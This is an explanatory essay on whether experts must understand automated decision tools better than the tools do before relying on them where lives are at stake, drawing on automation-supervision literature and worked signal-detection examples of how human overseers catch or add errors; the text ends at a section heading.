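# Must an expert understand a system better than it does before using it where lives depend on it? The standard and its application to machine learning

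## What the claim says and where it comes from

Under a proposed safety rule ("the standard"), an expert must understand a system better than it does before using it where lives depend on it. The standard applies to automated decision tools, meaning programs and control systems that diagnose patients, route aircraft or run reactors while a person supervises and is responsible for the result. If nobody understands a tool that well, it must be kept out of service or moved to work where its mistakes injure no one. The wording has no canonical source, but the ideas behind it come from psychologists, engineers and computer scientists who wrote, mostly between 1960 and the mid-1980s, about people supervising machines that did the job faster than they could.

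The claim rests on the argument that any such tool will eventually produce a wrong output, and somebody has to notice the error before it does harm. Noticing it takes knowledge that the tool lacks or failed to apply, so a supervisor without that knowledge can approve the tool's decisions but cannot check them.

In *The Creative Computer*, Michie and Johnston (1984) describe an early case, a program that diagnosed acute abdominal pain without explaining its diagnoses. They thought it could save lives, but the doctors involved kept using it only because higher authority pressed them to. Suppose the program diagnoses a passing stomach upset in a patient whose appendix is about to burst. Under the standard, a surgeon may rely on the program only if she knows enough about abdominal pain or about the program to see that this diagnosis is wrong.

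The same book also describes a hypothetical air traffic control computer that one day re-routes East Coast flights to Dallas and gives no reason. The controller must decide whether the computer has malfunctioned or has taken account of something he missed. If he cannot tell, any decision to follow or override the computer is a guess.

### The terms

A use is life-critical when a wrong output can directly cause death or serious injury. An expert is a person qualified in the task itself, such as a doctor, a pilot or an air-defence officer. The operator is whoever uses or supervises the system in service and may accept its output or override it, which means rejecting the output and acting on their own judgement. The expert and the operator are often the same person, but a night-shift technician may operate a system in a field where he holds no qualification. Similarly, an engineer who wrote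 software for reading X-rays may know all of its code but be unable to read an X-ray himself.

How a system got its behaviour also matters. In a rule-based program, a person wrote each rule, so an operator who doubts an output can ask which rules produced it and dispute any of them. A learned model gets its behaviour from data. Its developers choose a general mathematical form with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and run a procedure that changes these numbers until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rule or needs to know what it is.

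The roboticist Dean Pomerleau had this difficulty with a neural network that steered a van. The network went wrong when a bridge appeared, and he found out why only after extensive tests, according to Scientific American. It had been using the roadside grass to judge the direction of the road, although no programmer had written a rule about grass. On a much larger scale, medical researchers at Mount Sinai trained a network called Deep Patient on 12 years of health records from 700,000 patients. One of the researchers told Scientific American that the network could predict 90 diseases with very high accuracy without expert input.

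Some learned systems, however, can be understood by people. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, compares two early results. In the 1970s a group in Illinois had a program derive rules for diagnosing soybean diseases from 307 plants with confirmed diagnoses. On 376 new cases the program's rules misclassified one plant, while the rules the group had written with a plant pathologist, Barry Jacobsen, were right 83 per cent of the time. Jacobsen worked on his rules and raised the figure to 93 per cent, then gave up and adopted the program's rules, which he could read, as his own reference material.

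The other result came from chess. Ross Quinlan, a computer scientist from Sydney, had a program learn from 715 example positions to recognise when a knight is lost within three moves. The learning took 34 seconds of computing time, and the decision procedure it produced ran five times faster than the best program Quinlan could write by hand, which had taken him months. A chess master who looked at the procedure could not understand any of it.

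### Three strengths of the claim

"Understand a system better than it does" can mean at least three things, and they differ greatly in how much an operator would have to know.

The strongest reading, the task version, requires the operator to be better at the task than the tool is. The surgeon would have to diagnose abdominal pain better than the program does, at least in the cases where the program's errors matter. This standard is demanding, and it is hard to reconcile with the reasons hospitals buy such programs. Jacobsen, an established specialist in his field, would not have met it for soybeans.

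The workings version instead requires the operator to know which findings the tool weighed to reach its outputs, in what order, and by what rule. A surgeon could meet this requirement and still be worse at diagnosis than the tool, just as an examiner could follow a proof line by line and find the bad step without being able to produce the proof herself.

The limits version requires the least of the operator, who needs to know where the tool stops being reliable but not how it works inside. If its makers had tested the abdominal-pain program only on adults, for example, a surgeon who knew this would disregard its answer when the patient was a child. Most people understand a bathroom scale or a car's brakes this way. An operator who knows only the tool's limits is still exposed to errors well within its stated range.

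The three are not cumulative. A brilliant surgeon may know nothing about the program's limits, and a programmer who knows how it works may know little about medicine.

### Where the idea comes from

The earliest forerunner is a lecture by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) held that if people are to ward off disasters, their understanding of their machines should develop "pari passu" with the machines' performance, that is, at an equal pace. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but a machine that acts faster than its operators think may have finished its task before they work out what it was doing, and their criticism then comes too late. His example was a checkers program that learned from its own games and,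 after 10 to 20 hours of practice, could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener's demand is a milder form of the workings version, because he says that understanding has to keep up with performance but not that it has to be ahead.

Two decades later, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in industrial process plants, where operators' work had shrunk to watching the automatic controls and taking over when something went wrong. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) points out that engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, yet they ask the operator to monitor whether it is doing the job properly. Operators must first know what correct behaviour looks like. In some processes the right values change from minute to minute, so operators need special training or displays, which an employer can provide. The further difficulty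 is that a computer makes fully specified decisions faster than a person, on more dimensions and by more exact criteria, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. Operators can only judge more generally whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the plant uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough for these decisions, operators have no sound basis for accepting one and refusing another, which is why Bainbridge calls monitoring "an impossible task".

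She supports her conclusion with argument, not measurement, and it depends on the check having to happen at the computer's pace and on human judgement being inadequate to the decision. The paradox is weaker where a decision can wait an hour, or where the computer was bought to save labour rather than to exceed the staff's ability.

Bainbridge often supports the view that operators should understand their systems, but she offers little support for the task version. In most plants, the automation would be unnecessary if the operator knew the task better than it did. She does require "adequate" knowledge of the process, because without it an operator cannot devise a strategy for a situation that nobody foresaw. She also supports the workings version, conditionally. If the operator must monitor the details of the computer's decisions, the computer has to decide by methods, and at a speed, that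 he can follow, even if this makes it less efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with the computer cannot trace back through its decision to find where they diverge. Her paper does contain one outright prohibition, but it depends on reliability and would apply however well operators understood the system. Some failures unfold within seconds, too fast for any person to respond, and need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot supply one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says, the process should not be built.

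David Woods, then at the Westinghouse research centre in Pittsburgh, turned from control equipment to the advice-giving programs that artificial intelligence laboratories were producing in the 1980s. *Cognitive Technologies* (Woods 1985) describes an imaginary but typical one. The user starts a session and enters the data the program requests. The program returns a solution, perhaps with a justification, and the user accepts or overrides it. The user thus has two jobs, to gather data for the machine and to filter out its bad answers, but the designers have considered only the first. Developers judged these programs by whether their answers were "usually" correct, which left the user to handle the remaining cases.

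Woods asked what level of expertise it takes to recognise a wrong answer, or a situation beyond the machine's capabilities, and replied that very little was known. He suggested that a user might go by surface cues, such as an answer that looks odd for this type of problem. Or she might learn from experience that the machine tends to fail in certain situations, which is the simplest form of the limits version. She might also solve the problem herself and compare answers. That works only if she can solve it, and it means doing the job twice, so the gain in reliability is an open question. Woods noted in passing that engineers could model how users filter the machine's answers with signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise.

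His other argument concerns power. A doctor who refers a patient to a human specialist generally passes on both the authority to decide and the responsibility for the outcome. A doctor who uses a machine remains responsible but can only accept or reject its answer. Woods calls this a responsibility-authority double bind. One way out is to always reject the machine's answers, finding or inventing reasons to distrust it. The other is to stop deciding and never override the machine, because the penalty for a mistaken override is too high. He cites earlier studies that had observed the bind with simpler decision aids and in automated industrial plants. The bind matters for the standard because understanding helps only an operator who is free to act on it. A surgeon might satisfy all three versions and still follow a wrong output if her hospital punishes departures from the program.

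Woods comes closest to the limits version, though he put it as a question and never as a rule. He did not think it important which party knows more. He argued that the knowledge of person and machine usually overlaps in part, and that designers should ask how the two kinds fit together. The program could, for instance, criticise the user's plan and warn of side effects instead of giving answers.

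The British computer scientist Donald Michie thought it was up to the machine to be understandable. Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*, trace his notion of a "human window" to Michie (1982), in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*. The window is the range of methods that a human mind can follow, given how little it can store and how slowly it calculates. Michie and Johnston estimate that a person takes in about 30 bits of information a second, holds about seven items in short-term memory and makes about 18 elementary discriminations a second, with an error of around 50 per cent on such estimates. A program can fall outside the window on either side. One that looks up its answers in a gigantic table can't supply reasons for them, while a full account of how a program searched millions of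 possible continuations would be too long for anyone to read.

Their main example was a table of the first kind. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories had computed the best move for each of the four million positions in the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook. At a meeting in Toronto in 1977, he had two International Masters play the queen's side against the table. They repeatedly failed to win, although every position they faced could be won with correct play. The table's moves kept separating the king from the rook, which chess teaching forbids, and nobody could explain them except by pointing to the table. Michie and Johnston concluded that operators need to understand such systems to catch malfunctions. But the table's moves were correct, and a master supervising it by the accepted principles of chess would have overridden good ones.

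They concluded that a responsible design must make its decisions "not only scrutable but refutable", and that transparency must take priority where it conflicts with performance. This is the workings version of the claim, and they applied it selectively. They thought opacity harmless for tasks of low to middling complexity, so a manager could leave a scheduling program as a black box if it did better than he could. Michie made the same distinction in 1985, after the episode of the unreadable chess procedure. He held that some applications can tolerate a black box, but that control software for nuclear power stations and the American missile-warning system cannot. *The Importance of Explainability* (Ireson-Paine, 2024) quotes a 1982 passage in which he had already listed air traffic control. In *Machine intelligibility and the duality principle*, Muggleton and Michie (1996) still warned that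 dependence on opaque software threatened severe breakdowns.

Sources differ on whether people must be able to understand a program's calculation itself or only its explanations. Michie and Johnston took the stricter view in 1984. They wrote that a friendly display on top of an alien calculation would not be enough, and that engineers would have to rebuild the way the program itself solves problems. Baskar and colleagues draw on later work in which Michie graded learning programs by what they could communicate. They treat intelligibility as a relation between the system, its message and the person who receives it, so a program may use any method of calculation provided that it can convey the how and the why.

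The main opposing view is that proven performance is enough. Its supporters argue that if careful trials show a tool makes fewer fatal mistakes than the people who would otherwise decide, refusing to use it because it is poorly understood leads to more deaths. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and supporters see no reason to apply a stricter rule to software.

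## What it would mean to understand a system better than it does

A hospital would need a test to enforce the standard. The test would need questions with right answers and a way to score both the person and the system on them. Many tools can answer questions about patients or aircraft but not about themselves, so the comparison is possible for some kinds of understanding but not others.

The hospital and all the figures in this example are invented. The hospital has installed an alarm for sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. The alarm is a learned model that takes each patient's pulse, breathing rate, temperature, blood pressure and blood results every hour, calculates a risk between 0 and 1, and sounds if the risk passes 0.6. Three people know it well, each in a different way: a consultant in intensive care, the engineer who built it, and a nurse who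 has worked nights with it for two years.

They can know about the task, the alarm's internal calculation or its operating limits, which the task, workings and limits versions of the standard cover in turn. They can also know the alarm's behaviour, meaning when it will sound, because a person can learn to predict a tool's outputs without knowing how it produces them.

### The task

To test knowledge of the task, the hospital takes the records of 200 past patients, cut off at the same hour for the consultant and the alarm, and compares their predictions of which patients went on to develop sepsis. Suppose the alarm is right about 170 and the consultant about 160, so she fails on the total. She may still have been right about 18 of the 30 patients the alarm got wrong, in which case she knows something about sepsis that the alarm does not capture. A colleague who beats the alarm with 180 could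 be right about only 10 of those 30, if all his mistakes fall among them. "Better than the system" can therefore mean a higher total or being right where the system is wrong, and a supervisor needs the latter.

Comparing the person with the alarm is sound, since both can be tested on the same question and the alarm needs no model of itself. Scoring their answers is harder. If a doctor's worry leads to early antibiotics, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the worry is then scored as a mistake.

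### The internal calculation

Here the examiner secretly changes one of the alarm's parameters and asks the candidate to find the fault. If the alarm is a weighted sum of a few readings, an engineer can find it in minutes. Whether anyone could find it in a large neural network depends on methods for examining how such networks work internally.

Knowing how a tool works in general does not explain why it sounded an alarm for the patient in bed nine. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, distinguish these two kinds of explanation and point out that only the general kind is normally available before a decision. They also describe systems that label their outputs with words or symbols, such as "low blood pressure", but remain black boxes. A nurse who reads those words may act more sensibly, but she still could not find the changed parameter.

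The engineer can know exactly how the alarm works and confirm that it follows its formula, but judging whether the formula makes medical sense requires the consultant. *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations* (Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai, 2020) calls a model "explainable" when an expert can read it and apply it to new cases, and "explained" only when she also accepts it based on existing knowledge in her field. The survey also warns against using a model's weights to judge which attributes are important. In its example, measuring an object's length in metres instead of decimetres reverses which of two attributes looks more important, although the data are the same.

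Comparing a person's understanding with the system's doesn't set a usable pass mark for this kind of knowledge. The alarm multiplies and adds but contains no description of what it does. If understanding means describing the calculation, anyone who knows that the alarm adds up readings already understands it better than the alarm does, but if it means carrying out the calculation, nobody can do better than the alarm. The hospital would have to set a fixed requirement instead, such as finding the changed parameter within an hour.

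### Behaviour

A simple way to test whether someone understands the alarm's behaviour is to show them 20 new patients and ask, before the alarm runs, whether it will sound for each. The nurse might get 18 right without knowing any of its weights, while the consultant might get 13 because she predicts what she would have done herself. A person can at best match the alarm on this test, because the alarm can always reproduce its own outputs by running.

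Work on making learned rules teachable has produced a formal version of this test. In 1988 Michie sorted learning programs into three grades:

- **Weak:** the program's predictions improve as it receives more data.
- **Strong:** the program also states what it has learned in symbolic form, for example as written rules.
- **Ultra-strong:** the program also teaches its rule to a person, who then performs better than someone who has studied only the data.

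Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, place most modern machine learning in the weak grade. Quinlan's chess procedure, which a master could look at but not understand, would count as strong but not ultra-strong. Besold and Uckelman word the ultra-strong grade slightly differently, requiring the joint performance of person and program to rise. That is a weaker guarantee for a supervisor, because the pair can improve when the person merely learns to defer to the program more often. Neither wording requires the person to outperform the program.

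To make the top grade testable, Muggleton and colleagues borrowed the idea of a school reading test, in which a child reads a passage and answers questions on it. They define the comprehensibility of a rule P for a population S, written C(S, P), as the average accuracy people from S achieve when they study P briefly, lose sight of it, and then use it to classify new cases drawn at random from those it covers. If n people classify m cases each, and person i gets kᵢ of them right, then

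C(S, P) = (k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ) / (n × m).

Suppose the hospital replaces the alarm's formula with a learned rule that sounds the alarm if the breathing rate is above 22 and the upper blood pressure reading is below 100, or if blood lactate is above 4. Four nurses study the rule, then each classify ten new patients from memory. They get 9, 8, 6 and 9 right, so C is 32/40, or 0.80. Four other nurses study 20 past patients, each marked with the rule's output, but never see the rule itself. They get 6, 5, 7 and 4 right on the same ten patients, or 22/40, which is 0.55. The ultra-strong grade requires a gain like this difference of 0.25, though eight nurses are too few to establish one. In a real comparison by Muggleton and colleagues, students' mean score rose from 1.76 to 5.24 out of seven after they had seen a learned rule.

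The definition also covers inspection time, the average time people spend studying a rule before they use it. In another experiment with 78 students, those who took longer tended to score lower, with a moderate correlation of −0.38. Long study may therefore mean that people do not understand the rule.

The measure has two weaknesses as a test for supervisors. It counts an answer as correct if it matches the rule's output, whether or not the patient has sepsis. If the rule is right about 85 per cent of patients, a nurse who has a perfect score and relies on the rule will be wrong about the other 15 per cent. A random sample of test cases is also likely to miss rare failures. A pattern that occurs in one patient in 200 has only about a 5 per cent chance of appearing among ten cases.

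### Operating limits

To test understanding of the alarm's limits, the hospital goes back to the 200 patients and asks the nurse to name the 30 for whom the alarm is most likely to be wrong. This time her answer can be compared with the alarm's, because the alarm produces a numerical score. Its most doubtful outputs are the scores closest to the threshold of 0.6, so the examiner lists the 30 patients with those scores. If that list contains 9 of the alarm's actual errors and the nurse's contains 14, she understands the alarm's limits better than its scores show them.

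Of the four comparisons, this one fits the wording of the standard most closely, and it works whether or not the alarm has a model of itself in any richer sense. It does require the alarm's output to express doubt, because an alarm that gave only a yes or a no would provide no list to compare with the nurse's.

The dangerous errors are those where the alarm's figure is wrong but far from the threshold. Suppose a patient takes beta blockers, drugs that slow the heart. Infection would normally raise his pulse, but the drug holds it down, and the alarm calculates a risk of 0.2. The consultant knows what beta blockers do but not that the alarm depends heavily on pulse. The engineer knows how heavily it depends on pulse, and that it receives no list of medicines, but doesn't know what the drugs do. The nurse knows neither fact, but she has seen the alarm stay silent for several heart patients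 who turned out to be very ill, so she puts this patient on her list. She would fail the test of the calculation, and the engineer would fail the test of the task, but her knowledge is the most useful of the three for this patient.

### Elgin's account of understanding

A score on a set of cases is weak evidence about cases nobody thought to include. The philosopher Catherine Elgin has a broader account, which Bloomfield (2026) applies to safety engineering in *Understanding*. Elgin defines understanding as a commitment to a "comprehensive, systematically linked body of information" about a topic. The information must be based on fact and respond to reasons and evidence, and it must enable the person to draw nontrivial conclusions, to argue, and perhaps to act.

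A person must grasp the information as well as have it, which for Elgin includes knowing how to use it. A nurse who has memorised a leaflet on the alarm's limits does not grasp them until she can say what they imply for a patient the leaflet doesn't mention. Her beliefs don't all have to be literally true. Elgin calls simplifications "felicitous falsehoods" when they depart from the truth in a way that brings out what matters. "The alarm mostly watches the pulse" is false as a description of the formula, but it may still be the most useful thing for her to know about the alarm.

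Elgin also requires what Bloomfield calls tethering, which means that examples from the world must support the account, since an account can be consistent and still wrong. A person who understands also remains ready to revise her account, so she ought to change it if the alarm stays silent when it should have sounded. People are poor judges of whether they meet these conditions, so a hospital would learn little by asking its staff whether they understood the alarm. Bloomfield cites research on the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand a complex system in detail until somebody asks them to explain it step by step.

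The sepsis alarm probably doesn't understand anything by this definition. It contains linked information drawn from data, but the consultant cannot change its output by arguing with it, and its parameters stay fixed until the engineer retrains it. If it doesn't understand anything, anyone who understands the alarm at all understands it better than it does, so the comparison is no longer useful. The remaining question is whether a person understands enough for the decision at hand.

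### Testing whether understanding is sufficient

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a method built around that question. It is meant for the person who decides whether to deploy a system, not for the operator who later works with it. The method starts from an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The decision-maker then claims in writing that her understanding is sufficient and supports that claim with evidence.

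Her claim covers four things, different from the four above. She must understand the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision (including what follows if it is wrong), and why she is facing this decision and not an alternative. For the sepsis alarm, an alternative might be to hire more night nurses. If she has framed the choice badly, she can answer the wrong question even if she understands everything else.

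She has to show five capabilities for each object. The team worked out tests for a fictional robotics company that was considering using an AI agent to write its product code.

| Capability | What the decision-maker must do | A test the team devised |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Trace how the main claims follow from the evidence | Rebuild the routes from bad code to injury with the safety case closed |
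| Explain | Put the case into her own words | Explain the system without notes, so that the listener can restate its hazards |
| Predict | Say what follows if something changes | Forecast the effect of six hidden changes, with at least five answers correct or well reasoned |
| Challenge | Find plausible objections and weak simplifications | Find every error an expert has planted in an analysis |
| Revise | Say how the case would have to change to support the decision | State what evidence would reverse her recommendation |

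The expert does not have to reconstruct everything herself. Where she defers to a specialist, she must say so and explain why that is justified. This is looser than the standard, which requires the expert to understand the system herself.

The method also requires her to list what she does not fully understand and to record, for each gap, how much she does understand and whether her decision depends on it. In the robotics example, the decision-maker understood only the role of the AI model's internal architecture, but did not need to act on that gap because the decision rested on results alone. The decision did depend on the claimed performance of the human and technical checks on the agent's code, so the decision-maker had to close that gap, cover it by justified deference or treat it as a reason not to decide. At the hospital, not knowing the alarm's exact weights might be harmless, but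 the decision would depend on how the alarm behaves in patients on beta blockers.

The team devised these tests but did not run them on decision-makers, so nobody yet knows whether people who pass them make safer decisions. Candidates would mark several of the tests themselves, and the team had no revision test for the safety argument. Barrett and colleagues report that when team members wrote the statements, they had to admit gaps in their understanding of a case they had helped to build. This is some evidence for the register, although it comes from the method's developers, who were working on a fictional company.

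## How an operator's knowledge turns into caught errors

An operator who understands a system prevents harm only if she rejects its wrong outputs and replaces them with better ones. Simple arithmetic shows how often their final answer is wrong, and whether she has to be better at the task than the system.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose a hospital uses a program that names one of several causes for a patient's abdominal pain. The program and its figures are invented. A surgeon examines the patient and reads the program's diagnosis. She can accept this diagnosis as final. If she doubts it, she flags it and works out her own, which replaces the program's. She may still reach the same diagnosis as the program.

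When the program's diagnosis is wrong, the final diagnosis can be wrong because the operator didn't flag the error, or because she flagged it and then chose another wrong diagnosis. When the program is right, the final diagnosis can be wrong only if she flags the program's answer and then chooses a wrong one.

Signal detection theory describes the flagging step. Hanover College's *Signal Detection Theory* describes an early application to radar operators in the Second World War. Woods separates two quantities for a person who checks a machine's answers. For the surgeon, sensitivity is her ability to tell wrong diagnoses from right ones, and her response criterion is how much evidence she needs before she rejects a diagnosis, given how good or bad each possible outcome would be.

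We can score her doubt about each diagnosis from 0 to 100. Wrong diagnoses cause more doubt on average than right ones, but the two groups overlap because some wrong diagnoses look plausible and some right ones look odd. Sensitivity is the distance between the groups, and the criterion is the score above which she flags a diagnosis. If she lowers the criterion, she catches more errors but also flags more correct diagnoses. She needs greater sensitivity to catch more errors without flagging more correct diagnoses.

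In the standard version of the theory, the doubts in each group follow a normal curve of the same width. If h is the hit rate (the share of wrong diagnoses she flags) and f is the false-alarm rate (the share of right ones she flags), her sensitivity is

d′ = z(h) − z(f),

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If she flags 60 per cent of wrong diagnoses and 5 per cent of right ones, d′ is 0.25 + 1.64, or about 1.9. A surgeon who flagged at random would have equal rates and a d′ of zero.

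Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory*, name this separation of accuracy from bias as one of the theory's main advantages. A surgeon who flags few errors may lack knowledge, or she may know enough but fear the penalty for a mistaken override. Training would help in the first case but do little in the second. Sensitivity also depends on how the hospital presents the information. In two online experiments reported in *Humans Supervising Artificial Intelligence*, people checked information that an AI system had extracted from text, and both the briefing beforehand and the display's design changed how well they found errors.

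### The joint error rate

The remaining quantities in the calculation are the program's own error rate, e, and the surgeon's accuracy on flagged cases, which is r₁ where the program was wrong and r₂ where it was right.

The program is wrong in a share e of all cases. She flags a share h of those and corrects a share r₁ of the ones she flags, so she removes e × h × r₁ of the errors. The program is right in the remaining 1 − e. She flags a share f of those and gets a share 1 − r₂ of the flagged ones wrong, which adds new errors. The joint error rate is therefore

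J = e − e·h·r₁ + (1 − e)·f·(1 − r₂).

Let h be 0.6, f 0.05, r₁ 0.7 and r₂ 0.8. The table shows results for 10,000 patients and two programs, one wrong 5 per cent of the time and the other 0.5 per cent.

| | Program wrong 5% of the time | Program wrong 0.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses from the program | 500 | 50 |
| Of these, the surgeon flags | 300 | 30 |
| Of these, she corrects | 210 | 21 |
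| Right diagnoses from the program | 9,500 | 9,950 |
| Of these, the surgeon flags | 475 | about 498 |
| Of these, she spoils | 95 | about 100 |
| Final errors | 385 | about 129 |
| Joint error rate | 3.85% | about 1.3% |

The surgeon removes almost a quarter of the first program's errors, although she diagnoses much less accurately than it does. If she diagnosed all 10,000 patients with the same accuracies, she would be wrong about 2,050 of them, four times as many as the program. She helps because she mostly replaces answers that are unusually likely to be wrong. An operator can therefore reduce errors without meeting the plainest form of the task version of the standard, which requires her to be better than the program overall.

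With the better program, the same surgeon, no less skilled, more than doubles the number of errors because she has a tenth as many to catch and slightly more right answers to spoil. She removes as many errors as she adds when e·h·r₁ = (1 − e)·f·(1 − r₂), which happens when the program's error rate is about 2.3 per cent. The hospital should still buy the better program, because it would end up with 129 errors instead of 385, but it would have only 50 if she left the diagnoses alone. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) defines effective oversight as oversight that reliably reduces the risks of using a system. By that definition, she oversees the first program effectively but not the second.

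Equivalently, at these accuracies her flags reduce errors overall only if more than 22 per cent of the diagnoses she flags are wrong. That share is 39 per cent for the first program and 6 per cent for the second.

When the operator cannot tell good outputs from bad ones, h equals f, and she replaces a random selection of the program's answers with her own. She must be more accurate than the program overall for this to help. But greater accuracy isn't sufficient, since even a brilliant surgeon leaves every error in place if she never flags anything.

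The surgeon's effect also depends on what happens after she flags a patient. If flagged patients get a scan and a second opinion that raise both r₁ and r₂ to 0.95, the break-even point drops to about 0.44 per cent, and the surgeon slightly improves even the better program's results. She needs to know when to doubt the program, but somebody else can supply the correct answer, which favours the limits version of the standard.

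A yes-or-no tool such as a sepsis alarm is the opposite extreme. If a nurse immediately switches to the other answer whenever she doubts the alarm, she corrects every error she flags, but she also turns any correct answer she doubted into an error. With the same h and f, she would raise the error rate from 5 to 6.75 per cent.

### Where to set the criterion

A surgeon with a given sensitivity can still choose how readily she flags cases. In the next table, d′ stays at 1.9, her accuracy on flagged cases stays at 0.7 and 0.8, and only her criterion changes.

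| Right diagnoses she flags | Wrong diagnoses she flags | Joint error, program wrong 5% of the time | Joint error, program wrong 0.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12% | 4.61% | 0.48% |
| 1% | 33% | 4.02% | 0.58% |
| 5% | 60% | 3.85% | 1.29% |
| 20% | 85% | 5.81% | 4.18% |

With the better program, she helps only if she rarely intervenes, and then she catches about one in eight of its errors. A rule that tells operators to question the system often would make matters worse. The two ways out of the responsibility-authority bind that Woods described are never to override the system, which leaves the error rate at e, and always to override it, which replaces e with the operator's own error rate.

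An automatic monitor also has a criterion, the threshold at which it alerts its operator. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed factories, flight decks and control rooms in which a monitor tracks the process and alerts a person, who then examines the data. They treated the two as detectors in series that receive partly correlated, noisy information. Engineers usually set the monitor's threshold where its own detection and false-alarm rates are best. Sorkin and Woods found that this setting doesn't give the best performance for the pair, and that adjusting it to the operator's workload can improve their joint performance a great deal. If a sepsis alarm sounds so often that a nurse has half a minute for each alert, a higher threshold could leave her time to examine the remaining ones properly.

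The threshold also affects how much the operator can learn from an output. Woods reports that an output's value as evidence falls quickly if the monitor is biased for or against an event, even when the monitor is sensitive on its own. He concludes that the person should weigh the output as evidence rather than accept or reject it as a solution. Even so, a nurse who examines patients only when a sepsis alarm sounds can dismiss false alarms but will catch none of the cases the alarm misses.

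### Shared blind spots

The calculation so far uses averages, which can hide the cases where the person and the system fail together. Suppose a program misses 5 per cent of illnesses and a doctor, working separately, misses 10 per cent. If their failures were independent, both would miss 0.5 per cent. But suppose one illness in ten is hard to recognise. The program misses 41 per cent of the hard ones and 1 per cent of the rest, and the doctor misses 55 per cent of the hard ones and 5 per cent of the rest. Their averages are still 5 and 10 per cent, but both now miss 2.3 per cent of illnesses, almost five times the rate for independent failures.

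Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-Machine Diversity in the Use of Computerised Advisory Systems*, write the general relation as

P(both fail) = P(machine fails) × P(person fails) + covariance.

The covariance, which is 1.8 percentage points in the example, measures how far the cases that are hard for the machine are also hard for the person. If each tended to succeed where the other failed, the covariance would be negative and the pair would do better than if their errors were independent. Any competent person making a second check will catch some random lapses, but catching systematic errors takes a checker with different weaknesses.

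An operator who shares a program's blind spots has a lower hit rate on the errors that matter. Suppose the surgeon flags 80 per cent of the program's familiar errors but only 20 per cent of those involving conditions that surgeons also tend to miss. If two thirds of the errors are familiar, her hit rate is the 0.6 used above. If developers then repair the familiar errors, because users report those, her hit rate on the rest is 0.2. At that hit rate, she would raise even a 5 per cent error rate to 5.25 per cent. A learned model trained on doctors' past diagnoses is likely to share some of their mistakes from the start.

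Strigini and colleagues studied a tool that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays, after which a human reader decides whether to recall the patient. They modelled only missed cancers. The reader's overall rate of misses is her rate when the tool fails, weighted by how often it fails, plus her rate when it succeeds, weighted by how often it succeeds. The joint error formula has the same structure, and they show that such a relation can be rewritten as a straight line. With the surgeon's original figures, the line is

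J = 0.01 + 0.57e.

Even if the program were perfect, the surgeon and the program together would have a 1 per cent error rate, because she would still reject some right answers. The rate can fall below 1 per cent only if her behaviour changes.

Their worked example uses invented figures, though they describe the orders of magnitude as realistic. The tool misses 7 per cent of easy cancers and 41 per cent of difficult ones. Readers miss 14 per cent of easy cancers when the tool succeeds and 18 per cent when it fails. For difficult cancers, they miss 40 per cent when it succeeds and 90 per cent when it fails. If nine cancers in ten are easy, readers miss 18.9 per cent overall. Cutting the tool's failures on easy cancers tenfold lowers that only to 18.7 per cent, but the same cut on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1 per cent. Improving the tool helps most with cancers that readers miss much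 more often when it fails.

They warn that averages cannot show why readers miss 90 per cent of difficult cancers when the tool fails. The readers may depend on the tool, or the hardest cancers in that group may be too difficult for both. The overall miss rate also depends on the mix of cases, and is 23.5 per cent if two cancers in ten are difficult. A trial with an unusual set of patients can therefore give a misleading joint error rate for ordinary use.

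In a later mammography study, *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2013) found that the same aid helped some readers and hindered others.

### Time pressure and unequal costs

Lack of time can change the result in two ways. If the surgeon can check only a random half of the diagnoses, h and f both fall by half, and so does the good or harm she does. With the first program, the joint error rate would be 4.43 per cent instead of 3.85. Replacing diagnoses in a hurry is more dangerous. If she still checks every patient but her accuracy on flagged cases drops to 0.5 and 0.6, the joint rate rises to 5.4 per cent, and the hospital would do better without her check.

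Her attention may also depend on how good the program is. Strigini and colleagues point out that readers might unconsciously become less attentive if they notice that a tool has become more dependable, and the straight line would then no longer predict the effect of improving the tool. They doubt that attention would drop quickly in breast screening, where cancers are so rare that readers seldom see the tool miss one. The hit rate of 0.6 is only an assumption, and only experiments can show how often experts flag wrong outputs in practice.

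The joint error rate also counts every mistake equally. Suppose each of the better program's 50 errors sends home a patient whose appendix is about to burst, while the surgeon's errors only keep healthy people in hospital overnight. She prevents 21 dangerous discharges and causes about 100 unnecessary stays. If a dangerous discharge is at least five times as bad as an unnecessary stay, her supervision is worth having even though the number of errors more than doubles. If her errors are the dangerous ones instead, her supervision does more harm than good.

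The surgeon's threshold for replacing a diagnosis should therefore depend on how harmful each kind of error is. If leaving the program's error in place is as harmful as introducing one of her own, then with her usual accuracies she should replace a diagnosis when she thinks the chance that it is wrong is above 22 per cent. If leaving the error is ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 3 per cent.

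The calculation also requires agreement on what counts as an error. Langer and colleagues extend signal detection theory to unfair outputs, where somebody has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can measure a hit rate.

### Does control require a model?

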